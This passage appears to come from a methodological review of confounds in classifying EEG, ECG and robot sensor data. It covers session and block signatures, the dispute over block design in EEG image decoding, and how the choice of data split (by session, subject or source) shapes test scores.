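Step 4 removes the simplest differences and repeats the test. Subtracting each sample's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, separately for each channel, removes differences in level and scale. Stretching or compressing every sample to the same length removes differences in duration. If the classifier can no longer identify the session, the signature was probably an offset, a gain or a difference in tempo, and simple normalisation may be enough. If it still can, the signature is also in the shape of the signal.

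*FactoryNet* used this method on its robot sessions. One classifier received the average and spread of 21 channels in each stage of the task, together with the duration of each stage. Another received only durations and speed. A third received the shape of the signals, without their level, scale, duration or speed. The figures are balanced accuracies, here the average success rate over sessions:

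| Runs | Sessions | Chance | All features | Timing only | Shape only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UR3, normal | 4 | 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| KR10, normal | 5 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| UR3, faulty | 7 | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| KR10, faulty | 4 | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| UR3, one program, same two faults | 4 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.61 |

The paper gives this as three to five times chance, though the table's ratios for all features and for shape run from 2.4 to about 6. When the session names were shuffled, every score fell to chance. Separating normal from faulty runs kept the classifier from using the presence of a fault to tell sessions apart. The last row is a stricter test because it covers the same two faults on four days.

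Most sessions can be recognised from timing alone or from shape with all the timing removed, so correcting one still leaves the other as a signature. Some differences were crude, such as a logging rate of 49 readings per second in some UR3 sessions and about 8 in others. But even the most similar pair of UR3 sessions could be told apart with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.87. The drop from "all features" to "shape only" does not measure exactly what normalisation removed, because the two classifiers used different kinds of features.

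Recognisable sessions may also explain why more data didn't always help. A fault detector trained on 166 runs from the KR10's day-7 session scored an AUROC of 0.90 on other runs from that session. Training on all 1,263 KR10 runs outside the test set lowered the score to 0.80. *FactoryNet* suggests that the detector learned to recognise sessions from the one-class sessions, which supplied 68% of the larger training set. That is plausible, but one-class sessions made up even more of the UR3's larger training set, at 77%, and training on that set raised the score by 0.02 to 0.04.

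### When a recognisable session causes bias

A recognisable session may be harmless. Mørch-Pedersen, Nørregaard and Graff examined this in a 2026 article in *Biomedical Signal Processing and Control*, using 70,075 ECGs (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) from four Danish cohorts and the UK Biobank, a large British health study. Their network identified the correct cohort for 93.4% of the ECGs. Its F1 score, which is less sensitive to differences in cohort size, was lower, at 77.1%, so the network was probably much better at recognising some cohorts than others.

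They then varied the outcome the network had to predict, using sex as the easy one and diabetes as the difficult one, and how evenly that outcome was distributed between cohorts. Bias appeared only when the outcome was both hard to predict from the ECG and unevenly distributed.

The shortcut depends on an uneven distribution, as balanced groups show, and the toy data show that it also depends on how hard the classes are to separate by the signal. With class means of +0.25 and −0.25, the signal outweighed the session in a logistic regression in only about 2 samples in 1,000. With means of +2 and −2, the signal alone gives the right class 97.7% of the time, and the session can override it only when the signal is within 0.35 of zero, as it is in about 4% of samples.

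Still, I would not assume that an easy outcome prevents shortcut learning. The evidence for that here comes from a single outcome, sex. Shah and colleagues and Hermann and colleagues both found networks that relied on a less predictive feature over a more predictive one, so a network can still rely on the session even when the signal could predict the target.

Mørch-Pedersen and colleagues could not trace the cohort signature to any known factor, including the ECG device, its software, and the participants' sex, age and other illnesses. So a signature found clearly in step 3 may remain unexplained after step 4. The researchers recommend training a baseline model to separate the cohorts whenever confounding is possible, and using it to judge how strong the confounding is.

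### When the session is the label

The clearest case is a data set with one condition per session. ZuCo, the Zurich Cognitive Language Processing Corpus, contains EEG and eye movements from people reading English sentences, sometimes normally and sometimes to find a particular kind of fact, such as where somebody went to university. In *Reading Task Classification Using EEG and Eye-Tracking Data*, Hollenstein, Tröndle and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers to tell the two tasks apart.

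In the first version, ZuCo 1.0, each person did the two tasks on different days, so the session predicts the task with 100% accuracy. In ZuCo 2.0, other people did both tasks in a single session, alternating between them in 14 blocks of about 50 sentences. There, the session predicts the task with only 53% accuracy, which is the share of the more common task.

When the classifier was trained and tested on the same person, using the strength of the EEG at each electrode, its typical accuracy was 100% on ZuCo 1.0 in every frequency band and ranged from 70% to 92% on ZuCo 2.0. On people absent from the training data, accuracy was near chance for both versions. On ZuCo 1.0, the EEG from the first tenth of a person's eye fixations in a sentence was enough for more than 99% accuracy for most people, whereas on ZuCo 2.0 giving the classifier less of the sentence lowered its accuracy.

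ZuCo 1.0 also allowed a version of step 3 that keeps the task constant. Participants had done a third task, reading film reviews, with half the reviews in each session. Using the EEG at each electrode, a classifier identified the session from these sentences as accurately as it had distinguished the two original tasks. With eye movements or EEG averaged over electrodes, it was 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate. Hollenstein and colleagues conclude that the session cannot entirely explain the high scores, especially for the electrode features, where accuracy did not fall. I read the electrode result the other way. The task was the same in both sessions, so the classifier reached that accuracy from session differences alone. The EEG may still contain information about the reading task, but the near-perfect scores on ZuCo 1.0 are not evidence that it does.

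The newer recordings are better but still have some of the problem. A classifier could also use the electrode features to identify, with high accuracy, which of the 14 blocks a sentence came from, and its few mistakes were mostly between neighbouring blocks. Each block contained only one task, so some of the 92% may come from recognising blocks.

### What to do with the result

Pooling the data is reasonable, even when the sessions are easy to recognise, if no recorded group predicts the label better than the overall label rates do. A group that nobody recorded could still predict the label. *Label leakage through file headers* (2026) proposes a check of this kind as a condition for training on public mammography data, but states that passing it does not certify the quality of the data.

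Failing to recognise the sessions in step 3 is weaker reassurance, because a random forest working on single cells may miss what a deep network would find in the full recording. If the session predicts the label, the test is worth repeating with the kind of network and sample length planned for the real task.

If the groups predict the label but most contain both labels, the data are still useful. The session-only score and a within-session score should appear next to the network's score. The data can also be balanced by keeping equal numbers of positives and negatives in each session. In the four-session example this leaves 20, 60, 80 and 40 samples, half of the original 400. Giving the rarer label more weight keeps all the samples, but in the session with 90 positives, each of the 10 negatives would count nine times as much as a positive, so a few odd recordings could have a large effect.

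Schuler and Schuler balanced the skulls in their dataset by study, strain, stage of life and sex, which left 924 of 5,814. A classifier given only the recorded details then scored exactly at chance. They retrained their network on the balanced set, and it separated mutants from controls with an average AUROC of 0.77 to 0.79 within the matched groups. On studies it had not trained on, the average was 0.63 to 0.65. With the original pool, the AUROC had been 0.927.

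When most sessions have only one label, as with the KR10, the few mixed sessions must be used for testing. *FactoryNet* does this by evaluating its fault detectors within single sessions. The resulting test set is small, with 21 normal runs in each half of the day-7 session, so the score is very uncertain.

If all the positives come from one session and all the negatives from another, the researcher cannot tell from the data whether a network detects the target or the session, because either kind of network would make the same predictions on every sample. Changing the split or the network does not help. Holding out either session leaves only one label in the training data, and shuffling labels within a session changes nothing because they are all the same. The researcher can still claim that the classifier works on new samples from the same sessions, but not that it detects the target.

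Missing records can have a similar effect. The matched skulls still contain information that separates mutants from controls, but nobody recorded the scanner, scanning session or batch for each animal. Schuler and Schuler therefore cannot say whether their network learned skull shape or scanning differences. If a laboratory can recover these details from its logs, it can repeat the check with them. Otherwise it needs new recordings in which both labels occur under the same conditions, which was one of the main reasons for making ZuCo 2.0.

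## Recording one condition per block: the dispute over EEG image decoding

New recordings help only if the label does not depend on when the data were recorded. ZuCo 2.0 put both reading tasks into one session, but a classifier could still recognise its 14 single-task blocks. The longest argument about such blocks concerns a different task, identifying from a person's EEG what kind of picture they are viewing. It began with a reported accuracy of 83% over 40 kinds of picture.

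### Why blocks tie the label to time

Suppose a subject views 50 images of dogs, then 50 of pianos, then 50 of pizzas in one session. Anything in the signal that reveals when a sample was recorded also reveals its label.

An EEG sample can reveal when it was recorded because EEG has strong *temporal autocorrelation*, meaning that samples recorded close together resemble each other more than samples recorded far apart. Slow drift is the simplest cause. If the voltage at one electrode rises by 1 microvolt per second, a 25-second block of dog images covers 0 to 25 microvolts, and a block of piano images that starts ten seconds after the first ends covers 35 to 60. A classifier can then tell dogs from pianos using a single reading. Real drift rises and falls, but a network can compensate by combining dozens of electrodes that drift in different ways. If the researcher splits the samples at random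 into training and test sets, almost every test sample has training samples with the same label from a few seconds before or after.

Scoring within a session does not rule out shortcut learning when each condition is recorded in a single block. If the 80 positives in session A of the toy data came first and the 20 negatives afterwards, a network that only told early samples from late ones would classify every sample in the session correctly, so even its balanced accuracy would be 100%.

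### The 2017 result and the first critique

In *Deep Learning Human Mind for Automated Visual Classification* (2017), Spampinato, Palazzo and colleagues showed six people 2,000 photographs, 50 from each of 40 classes. Each person saw all 50 photographs of a class in a single block, for half a second each, followed by ten seconds of blank screen. The researchers trained their network on the EEG responses to 80% of the photographs, so a typical test sample had about 40 training samples from the same 25 seconds. The network classified 82.9% of test samples correctly, compared with the 2.5% expected from guessing.

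Li, Johansen and colleagues (2018), in *Training on the test set?*, reran the released code on the released data and got 93.7% accuracy. When they gave the network only a single millisecond of the recording, chosen at random from the time the picture was on screen, it still scored 92.9%. The brain's response to a picture unfolds over hundreds of milliseconds, so one random instant should carry little of it, whereas a drifted voltage is present throughout.

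They also recorded one person looking at the same pictures, once in blocks and once in random order. The table gives the best score among five classifiers, with chance again at 2.5%.

| Order of pictures | Labels | Unfiltered | Filtered to 14–71 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | True classes | 100% | 60.5% |
| Random | True classes | 2.7% | 3.4% |
| Random | One arbitrary label per block | 100% | 47.7% |

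The most informative result is in the last row, where each stretch of 50 mixed pictures received one made-up label. Nothing about the pictures could help the classifiers predict these labels, but they still did about as well as on the real blocks.

Li and colleagues also trained on five of the original six people and tested on the sixth. Accuracy fell to between about 2% and 4%. Each class had only one block per person, so keeping the test blocks out of training meant testing on a person the classifier had not been trained on. Accuracy could therefore have fallen because genuine responses to the pictures differ from person to person, which makes this result weaker evidence than the one from the made-up labels.

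Finally, they filtered the slow activity out of the original data, and the original network's accuracy fell from about 93% to about 30%, so most of its score had come from drift. But 30% is still twelve times chance, and the dispute since then has largely been about where the remaining accuracy comes from.

### The reply

In *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (2020), Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues conceded that the 2017 analysis had mistakenly used unfiltered data and that drift had inflated its result. They then filtered the data and tried several networks. Their newer network, EEG-ChannelNet, reached 48.8% accuracy using only activity between 55 and 95 Hz.

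They thought such fast activity was unlikely to carry a slow correlation, since a 70 Hz wave completes a cycle every 14 milliseconds. But the *strength* of a fast rhythm can rise and fall over minutes, and a filter that keeps the rhythm also keeps those changes. Testing their argument therefore requires measuring how well a classifier can recognise the block from this band alone, which was not done until later.

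Their second argument used the blank screens between blocks. If a network recognises blocks by drift, it should assign a blank period to the block just before or just after it. Four networks did so between 3.8% and 9.1% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. This is evidence against a signature that changes smoothly from one block to the next, but it doesn't rule out one that changes when the pictures stop, for example because people relax their faces or let their eyes wander. The networks were also never trained on blank screens, so they may have classified those periods poorly for that reason instead.

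Palazzo and colleagues then repeated the experiment with made-up block labels, using six people and 25 pictures per class in random order. Their networks scored at most 11.4% on the block labels, far less than Li and colleagues had found, and were at chance on the true classes. So drift was weaker in these recordings. The comparison with their block data is uneven, because the block data came from four separate sessions of ten classes each. A classifier that recognised only the session would score 10% over the 40 classes. The random-order data came from a single session, so a classifier could not gain accuracy this way.

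The original team blamed the critics' design for the difference. Li and colleagues had kept their subject watching for 23 minutes, against "about 4 minutes" per session in the original (nearly six counting the blanks), and attention to a dull task starts to fade within about eight. An inattentive subject's recording would contain little response to the pictures and mostly drift. In support, the team compared four recordings. The critics' network beat chance by more as the recordings got longer, from 4.4 percentage points at 4 minutes to 61.9 at 28. The trend is plausible, but the figures come from two laboratories and from tests with different numbers of labels, so length is only one of several differences between the recordings.

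They also objected that when a new kind of picture appears every half second, the brain is still responding to one when the next arrives. This is a fair criticism of both laboratories' random-order recordings, and it could explain why neither found anything in them.

### Does pooling people reduce the effect?

Palazzo and colleagues' remaining argument was that their critics had trained a separate classifier for each person, while the original study pooled all six people. They reasoned that drift differs between people, so a pooled network should learn to discount it. Their own results can be used to test this, because a classifier can predict the made-up block labels only from when the signals were recorded.

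| Network | Real data, one person at a time | Real data, pooled | Added drift, one person at a time | Added drift, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 2017 network | 5.4% | 6.9% | 8.8% | 9.6% |
| EEGNet | 9.1% | 7.4% | 68.2% | 82.6% |
| SyncNet | 10.7% | 9.9% | 41.2% | 11.8% |
| EEG-ChannelNet | 8.9% | 15.8% | 52.1% | 71.9% |
| Critics' network | 19.6% | 15.5% | 47.2% | 3.0% |

The data for the two right-hand columns were deliberately filtered the wrong way to create a strong pattern over time. In those columns, pooling sharply reduced the scores of two networks, both of which begin by processing each electrode separately, but raised the scores of the other three. On the real data, it nearly doubled the score of EEG-ChannelNet, the network that produced the 48.8% result. Pooling is therefore not a general safeguard. A network that can recognise the person can learn each person's blocks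 separately, and the test set contains the same people and blocks.

It matters whether all six people saw the classes in the same order. If they did, time predicts the class in the same way for everyone, and pooling would not weaken the link between time and class. Li and colleagues received the order for one person and state that they do not know whether the others differed. Palazzo and colleagues' description of the recordings does not make this clear either.

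### Decoding watermelons

Both groups had worked with signals that might mix drift with a response to pictures. In *Beware of Overestimated Decoding Performance Arising from Temporal Autocorrelations in Electroencephalogram Signals*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) eliminated any brain response by putting 64-electrode EEG caps on ten watermelons and recording each for more than an hour. The electrodes and amplifier still produce a signal that drifts. For comparison, they used existing recordings of ten people listening to speech.

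They cut both sets of recordings into pieces according to the timetables of three well-known experiments and gave each piece the label it would have had in that experiment. The first was the 40-class picture experiment. In the second, people watched 40 one-minute clips in four classes of emotion. In the third, people heard eight six-minute mixtures of two voices and attended to the left or the right one.

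Their analysis treats each continuous stretch with one label as a *domain*, z. If a sample x contains no information about its label y except through the stretch it came from, then

p(y | x) = ∫ p(y | z) p(z | x) dz.

The formula combines the two conditions for any recording shortcut. The factor p(z | x) measures how well the signal identifies the stretch, and p(y | z) measures how well the stretch predicts the label. With a finite number of stretches, the integral is a sum. Suppose a network gives a sample a 60% chance of coming from one "left" stretch, 30% from another "left" stretch and 10% from a "right" one. The predicted probability of "left" is then 90%. Confusing two stretches with the same label therefore doesn't reduce the network's accuracy.

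A small convolutional network gave these accuracies:

| Experiment imitated | Chance | Watermelons | People hearing speech | Watermelons, new stretches | People, new stretches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 picture classes | 2.5% | 88.8% | 69.8% | – | – |
| 4 emotions | 25% | 88.7% | 74.4% | 24.7% | 25.3% |
| Left or right voice | 50% | 82.7% | 93.3% | 50.0% | 59.3% |

When the test data came from stretches absent from training, accuracy fell to about chance, though the 59.3% is a little higher. The picture experiment has only one stretch per class, so this test was impossible there. Xu and colleagues instead trained the network on 34 classes and tested it on the other six. It assigned almost 80% of these samples to a class recorded just before or after the correct one, in recordings from both watermelons and people. Palazzo and colleagues had looked for this behaviour in the blank-screen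 data and barely found it, but Xu's recordings kept their slow drift and nothing changed for the subject between blocks.

Xu and colleagues also ran the missing test on fast activity. Using only 55–95 Hz, their network identified the 40 picture classes with 42.2% accuracy in recordings from watermelons and 61.6% in recordings from people who were not looking at the pictures. EEG-ChannelNet's 48.8% lies between the two, so a score of that size in that band is not evidence that someone responded to the pictures. In the human recordings, the strength of the activity was correlated over long delays at every frequency. The watermelon result is harder to explain, because the long-delay correlations in those recordings were mainly below 8 Hz and near the 50 Hz mains frequency.

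Pooling subjects did little to improve generalisation in these data. Networks trained on several subjects together scored 80.6% on other samples from the same watermelons and 68.9% on other samples from the same people, but they scored at chance on new watermelons and new people. An automatic classifier picked the "right" class out of 50 for 26.8% of the pictures that an image generator produced from the watermelon signals, against 2% by chance.

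Recordings from watermelons can show that the time of recording alone is enough to produce scores like these, but not how much it contributed to a particular human result. Xu and colleagues themselves name studies of pictures, emotion, sleep and attention that do not depend on this effect. They offer no method for stopping a network from learning to recognise the block during training.

### What random order leaves

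If EEG carries information about pictures, a classifier with enough data should be able to decode it even when the pictures are shown in random order. Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues tested this in *Object classification from randomized EEG trials* (2021) with one man who viewed 40,000 pictures over half a year, 1,000 from each of 40 classes. Each picture stayed on screen for two seconds, followed by a one-second blank, so responses had time to fade. Chance was 2.5%. EEGNet, the best of eight classifiers, reached 7.0% accuracy, and two others reached about 5%. EEG-ChannelNet scored exactly at chance, and the 2017 network scored 2.2%.

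Each run lasted 20 minutes, longer than Palazzo and colleagues recommend. But the averaged signal showed a clear response to the pictures in all 100 runs, so the man was at least seeing them.

Ahmed and colleagues also describe a test from the later version of Li and colleagues' paper, which trained on data from one session and tested on data from another. When both sessions used the same block order, accuracy was lower than within a session but still inflated. When the orders differed, accuracy dropped to chance. This is stronger evidence than the test on a new person, because tired subjects or a shifted cap would have lowered accuracy in the same-order test too.

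The exchange continued without agreement. Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues (2022) argued in *Confounds in the Data* that EEG-ChannelNet did not fix the problem in the data. In *Still an Ineffective Method With supertrials/ERPs*, Bharadwaj, Wilbur and Siskind (2023) averaged many trials of each class from a large data set that did not have the block problem. Some methods then beat chance, but EEG-ChannelNet did not. Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues (2024) called that evaluation ineffective and unfair in *Rebuttal to 'Comments on 'Decoding Brain Representations by Multimodal Learning''*.

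On the 2017 data, the critics have the better case. Palazzo and colleagues showed that drift varies with the recording and that the critics' sessions probably had a lot of it. They did not show that the remaining 50% accuracy came from the pictures, and their network performed at chance on the largest random-order data set. A single half-second of EEG seems to contain a little information about the picture's class, enough for 7% accuracy in one well-studied man.

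Most later work presents images in random order and uses a different task. *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025) uses recordings of ten people who saw pictures in random order for a tenth of a second each. The task is to identify which of 200 pictures a person saw. Each test picture appeared 80 times, so researchers can remove much of the noise by averaging. The paper reports that image models adjusted to human judgements of similarity improve retrieval. Scores on this task are weak evidence of how well a class can be recognised from one brief viewing. *The Repeated-Stimulus Confound in Electroencephalography* (2025) examines another problem, which repetition itself causes.

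By 2026, papers were themselves warning about the danger of recording in blocks. *Brain-to-Image Generation* (2026) lists blocks combined with random trial splits as a known cause of inflated scores, and explicitly does not claim to decode single trials or new people. *Handwriting decoding as a challenging motor task for EEG Foundation Models* (2026) examines a data set in which people wrote each letter in its own block. The classifier tended to confuse neighbouring letters of the alphabet, such as f and g, even where the pen movements are not clearly similar. If the letters were recorded in alphabetical order, a classifier that decoded recording time would produce this pattern of errors.

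### What shuffling the labels can rule out

Outside image decoding, the same question can be harder to settle because what the classifier is meant to detect may last for a whole block. In *Detection of latent brain states from spontaneous neural activity in the amygdala*, Aucoin, Lin and Gothard (2025) asked whether a monkey's brain activity differs between social and non-social situations even when nothing is touching it. Three macaques received alternating blocks of gentle grooming by a trusted person and gentle puffs of air. Electrodes in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, recorded the summed activity of nearby neurons. The researchers took roughly half a second from each pause between touches and turned it into a spectrogram, an image of each frequency's strength over time. For every session and every part of the amygdala, they trained a separate classifier to tell grooming blocks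 from airflow blocks.

They divided the spectrograms at random, 80% for training and 10% each for validation and testing, and repeated this 50 times. To estimate chance accuracy, they shuffled the training labels and trained again. In every session, the lowest accuracy with the true labels was higher than the highest with shuffled labels.

The shuffled runs show that the accuracy was not a fluke of a small test set. Aucoin and colleagues also intended them to rule out a large contribution from correlated noise, but the runs can't do that. Shuffling labels one spectrogram at a time gives every block a mixture of both labels, so recognising the block no longer helps. The score then falls to chance whether the original classifier relied on the social situation or on the block.

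Some details of the procedure make block recognition easier. Electrodes in the same part of the amygdala contributed separate spectrograms from the same moment, and a random split can put one in the training set and another in the test set. The researchers also balanced the classes by resampling grooming spectrograms with replacement before splitting the data, so exact copies could end up in both sets. A linear classifier did poorly where a nonlinear one succeeded, which Aucoin and colleagues take to mean that the signal needs a nonlinear description. They may be right, but a steady drift through alternating blocks would produce the same pattern, because grooming and airflow would then occupy alternating ranges of values that no single threshold can separate.

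Part of the effect is probably real. The monkeys' heart rates were lower during grooming, and an earlier study of single neurons in the same animals found that the groomer's presence alone changed how the neurons fired. Aucoin and colleagues claim only that information about the situation is present within a session. They say they do not know which features the classifiers used. They also report that the classifiers did not transfer to other sessions, which they expected because the electrodes were in different places each time.

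A stricter test would train on some blocks and evaluate on others from the same session. To check whether the result is significant, one can shuffle the labels of whole blocks and repeat the procedure, but this needs enough blocks. With three blocks for each of two conditions, there are 20 ways to arrange the labels. Swapping the two condition names leaves the accuracy unchanged, so only 10 are distinct and the p-value cannot fall below 0.1. With four blocks per condition, there are 35 distinct arrangements and the p-value can fall to 0.03.

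### Rules for ordering conditions

Interleaving conditions is better than recording them in blocks wherever the experiment allows it. Ahmed and colleagues put ten pictures of each class into every run of 400 and shuffled them within the run, so neither the run nor the session predicted the class. The drawback, as Palazzo and colleagues point out, is that people tend to respond faster and more consistently when a condition stays the same. Longer pauses between stimuli at least keep the responses from overlapping.

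Some conditions, such as grooming or a mood, can't switch on and off every second, so they have to be recorded in blocks. It then helps to repeat each condition in several blocks that lie well apart, and to keep whole blocks for testing. The order ABBA is better than ABAB because both conditions then have the same average time, so a steady drift shifts them equally. A network can still memorise four separate blocks, so it still has to be tested on new ones. Repeating a condition in consecutive blocks helps less. In *EEGFaceSem* (2026), people looked for a different feature of faces in each task, such as a smile, and did the four blocks of a task one after another. Each block mixed faces with and without the feature in random order, so a classifier could use time to identify the task but not which faces have the feature. *EEGFaceSem* warns that block effects remain possible.

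Changing how the data is split cannot fully make up for recording each category in only one block. *CrossPT-EEG* (2024) trains on the first 30 pictures of each category and tests on the last 20, which puts more time between most test samples and the nearest training samples. But if all of a category's pictures appear in one block, its test samples still come from the same block as its training samples.

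It helps to vary the order of conditions across subjects, and across sessions of the same subject, and to record each order used. Electrode gel dries and people tire in roughly the same way in every session. If the order is fixed, these changes can predict the label even for a person or session not in the training data, as the same-order sessions in the dispute over EEG image decoding showed.

Finally, it helps to record periods in which nothing happens. Short blanks between blocks allow the test that Palazzo and colleagues ran. A longer recording with the same equipment and timetable but no change of condition is more useful, because researchers can label it as if the experiment had taken place, as Xu and colleagues did, and run the whole analysis on it. Any accuracy above chance then shows how accurately that network can classify that laboratory's recordings from time alone.

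## Splitting the data by session, subject and stimulus

A test score describes performance on data that are new in some respects and familiar in others, and the split determines which.

### What each split holds out

| Split | New in the test set | Still shared with training | Use it imitates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segment-wise | Samples | Session, person, device, stimuli | Filling gaps in an existing recording |
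| Session-wise | Sessions | Person, usually device | A known user on another day |
| Subject-wise | People | Site, device, stimuli | A new patient at the same clinic |
| Source-wise | Hospitals, devices or data sets | Often the task and the stimuli | A clinic that supplied no training data |
| Joint, by subject and stimulus | People and stimuli | Site, device | A new person watching a new video |

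The last four are all group-wise splits, each with a different unit as the group. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) recommends choosing among them by first deciding what will be new when the classifier is in use. When a patient controls a communication device by EEG every day, the sessions are new but the person is the same, so a session-wise split within that patient is appropriate and a score on other people would be irrelevant. A screening test for new patients needs a subject-wise split, and one for sale to other hospitals needs a source-wise split.

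Recordings are often too scarce to set many aside for testing, so researchers use *cross-validation*. They divide the data into k parts, called folds, and train k times, each time testing on the fold they left out. *Leave-one-subject-out* makes each person a fold, and *leave-N-subjects-out* puts several people in each. *The role of data partitioning on the performance of EEG-based deep learning* (2025) also describes nested versions, which divide the remaining people again into a training set and a validation set. Researchers use the validation set to choose settings and decide when to stop training, so the test set affects neither decision. Ten outer folds for testing and ten inner folds for validation require 100 training runs.

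Group-wise splits also show how small many data sets are. Baygin and colleagues point out that 600 EEG samples from 30 people count as only 30 independent units for a claim about new people. If a classifier diagnoses 21 of the 30 correctly, its accuracy is 70% with a standard error of about 8 percentage points. Treating the 600 samples as independent would wrongly reduce that error to about 2 points. Repeating a segment-wise split many times makes the average score steadier, but the score still measures performance on people whose data are also in the training set.

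### One label or several per person

Wang and colleagues compared segment-wise with subject-wise splits on two kinds of EEG task. In tasks where each person contributed several classes, such as different emotions or imagined movements, switching to a subject-wise split lowered F1 by 0.6 to 1.9 points. In disease detection tasks, where each person had only one class, it lowered F1 by 38 to 50 points.

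The experiment with shuffled Parkinson's diagnoses helps explain the larger loss. The network scored 98.15% on the shuffled diagnoses with a segment-wise split but fell to chance with a subject-wise split, because what it had learned about each person did not help it classify new people.

Despite this last result, the subject-wise score with the real diagnoses could still depend on shortcuts. Shuffling the diagnoses also breaks any link they had with an amplifier or a recording period, so a network that relied on such a link would have fallen to chance too.

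Wang and colleagues first posted their paper in October 2024 and have since rewritten it. An earlier version compares four networks on the same EEG recordings, from 88 people with Alzheimer's disease, frontotemporal dementia or neither. All figures are F1 scores in percent:

| Network | Naming the person | Diagnosis, segment-wise | Diagnosis, subject-wise | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 30.9 | 55.5 | 43.8 | 11.7 |
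| Temporal convolutional network | 86.1 | 80.3 | 47.3 | 32.9 |
| Transformer | 98.0 | 96.9 | 48.1 | 48.8 |
| Medformer | 98.7 | 97.6 | 48.7 | 48.8 |

The four networks score within 5 points of each other on new people but differ by up to 42 points on the segment-wise split, where their ranking matches how well they recognise individuals. Choosing a network by its segment-wise score here would mostly mean choosing the one that recognises individuals best.

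This happened even with many people in the data. The earlier version also used heart recordings from 17,596 people, and Medformer still scored 71.2% on a segment-wise split with shuffled diagnoses, more than the 60.0% it scored on new people with the real diagnoses.

A large loss can also come from overlapping samples. One data set in that version used infrared light to measure blood oxygen in the brain, and each person contributed both classes. The transformer's F1 score was 83.7% on a segment-wise split and 55.0% on new people. But the samples overlapped by 80%, so a random split put nearly identical pieces of signal into the training and test sets. When the researchers instead cut each person's recording into successive stretches for training and testing, the score fell to 59.0%, even though the same people were in both sets. Most of the loss therefore came from removing the overlap rather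 than from testing on new people.

### A small loss in ADHD detection

*Subject-independent classification of ADHD from pediatric EEG* (Geethapriya and Pattabiraman, 2026) reports a result that seems to conflict with these. The data come from 121 children, 61 with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and 60 without, who counted cartoon characters while 19 electrodes recorded their EEG. The researchers cut the recordings into 4,173 four-second samples and ran ten-fold cross-validation with each kind of split. Each child has one label, so one would expect a large loss.

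| Classifier | Input | Accuracy, segment-wise | Accuracy, subject-wise | Loss | AUROC, subject-wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | Band power | 90.0% | 65.6% | 24.4 | 0.72 |
| Random forest | Band power | 86.3% | 65.1% | 21.2 | 0.70 |
| Logistic regression | Band power | 73.8% | 59.9% | 13.9 | 0.63 |
| Convolutional network | Filtered EEG | 75.2% | 72.7% | 2.5 | 0.72 |
| Convolutional and recurrent network | Filtered EEG | 72.5% | 65.7% | 6.9 | 0.74 |
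| Recurrent network | Filtered EEG | 65.3% | 61.6% | 3.7 | 0.63 |

Band power is the strength of the EEG in each of five frequency ranges at each electrode. A support vector machine (SVM) is a classical method that can draw curved boundaries between classes.

Geethapriya and Pattabiraman attribute the difference mainly to the input. They argue that band power reflects fixed traits such as skull thickness and electrode impedance, whereas convolutional filters respond to brief waveforms. They have not tested whether their networks contain information about identity.

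The input is probably part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it, because logistic regression received the same features as the SVM and lost much less. Convolution doesn't reliably prevent such losses, since the temporal convolutional network lost 33 points on the dementia data.

A likelier explanation is that the ADHD networks never memorised the children. A convolutional network that had memorised them could have scored close to 100% on the segment-wise split, as the transformer did in the dementia data. This one reached only 75.2%, so its accuracy had little room to fall when the data were split by child. It was small, with about 150,000 weights, and it trained with dropout, which switches off random units to discourage memorisation. The researchers also tuned their networks on children kept out of training. If they used the same children to decide when to stop training in the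 segment-wise runs, training would have ended around the point where memorising the other children no longer helped. The SVM's settings came from cross-validation inside the training data, which may have favoured memorisation if samples from the same child also appeared in different folds.

The 2.5-point loss is also uncertain. The convolutional network's subject-wise accuracy varied between folds with a standard deviation of 9.3 points, and its AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.72. Adding recurrent layers to a convolutional network raised the loss to 6.9 points, so the small loss does not hold for convolutional networks in general.

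On new children, the SVM and the convolutional network had the same AUROC, so they ranked the samples equally well overall. At the default threshold, the network flagged 88% of the ADHD samples but also 47% of the samples from healthy children, and some of its advantage in accuracy may come from where that threshold lay. A small drop in accuracy when the split changes is therefore weak evidence of a good classifier, since one that only guesses would show no drop. Shuffling the diagnoses among the children and repeating the segment-wise runs, as Wang and colleagues did, would show directly how well each classifier could memorise them.

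### Holding out whole hospitals

A subject-wise split can still overestimate performance if the classifier is meant for a different hospital. Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024) measured this overestimate in *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*. They pooled 103,438 ECGs from five sources in China, the United States and Europe, and trained four kinds of classifier to recognise 16 diagnoses and normal heart rhythm.

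In each round they set one source aside to play the part of the new hospital. From the other four they estimated how well a classifier would do there, once with ordinary 4-fold cross-validation, which mixes the sources, and once with *leave-source-out* validation, which makes each source a fold. Then they trained on all four and measured the actual AUROC on the fifth. The table gives the estimate minus the actual value, for the AUROC averaged over diagnoses:

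| Classifier | Mixed folds: mean error | Mixed folds: standard deviation | Leave-source-out: mean error | Leave-source-out: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual network | +0.112 | 0.113 | −0.006 | 0.137 |
| Transformer | +0.040 | 0.026 | −0.030 | 0.034 |
| Logistic regression | +0.047 | 0.041 | +0.001 | 0.045 |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | +0.068 | 0.033 | +0.004 | 0.026 |

Mixed-fold estimates were too optimistic for every classifier, while leave-source-out estimates were nearly right on average. Leinonen and colleagues also calculated the AUROC a second way, by pooling all diagnoses, which makes eight comparisons. Leave-source-out estimates varied more from one hospital to the next in seven of them, but their typical error, counting both bias and variation, was smaller in all eight.

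The claim that leave-source-out estimates are nearly right on average is based on only five sources. For the residual network, a standard deviation of 0.137 over five rounds gives a standard error of about 0.06, so the estimates could still be moderately biased in either direction. In principle, they are likely to be somewhat pessimistic, because each fold trains on three sources while the final classifier trains on four. With data from only two or three hospitals, this effect could be large.

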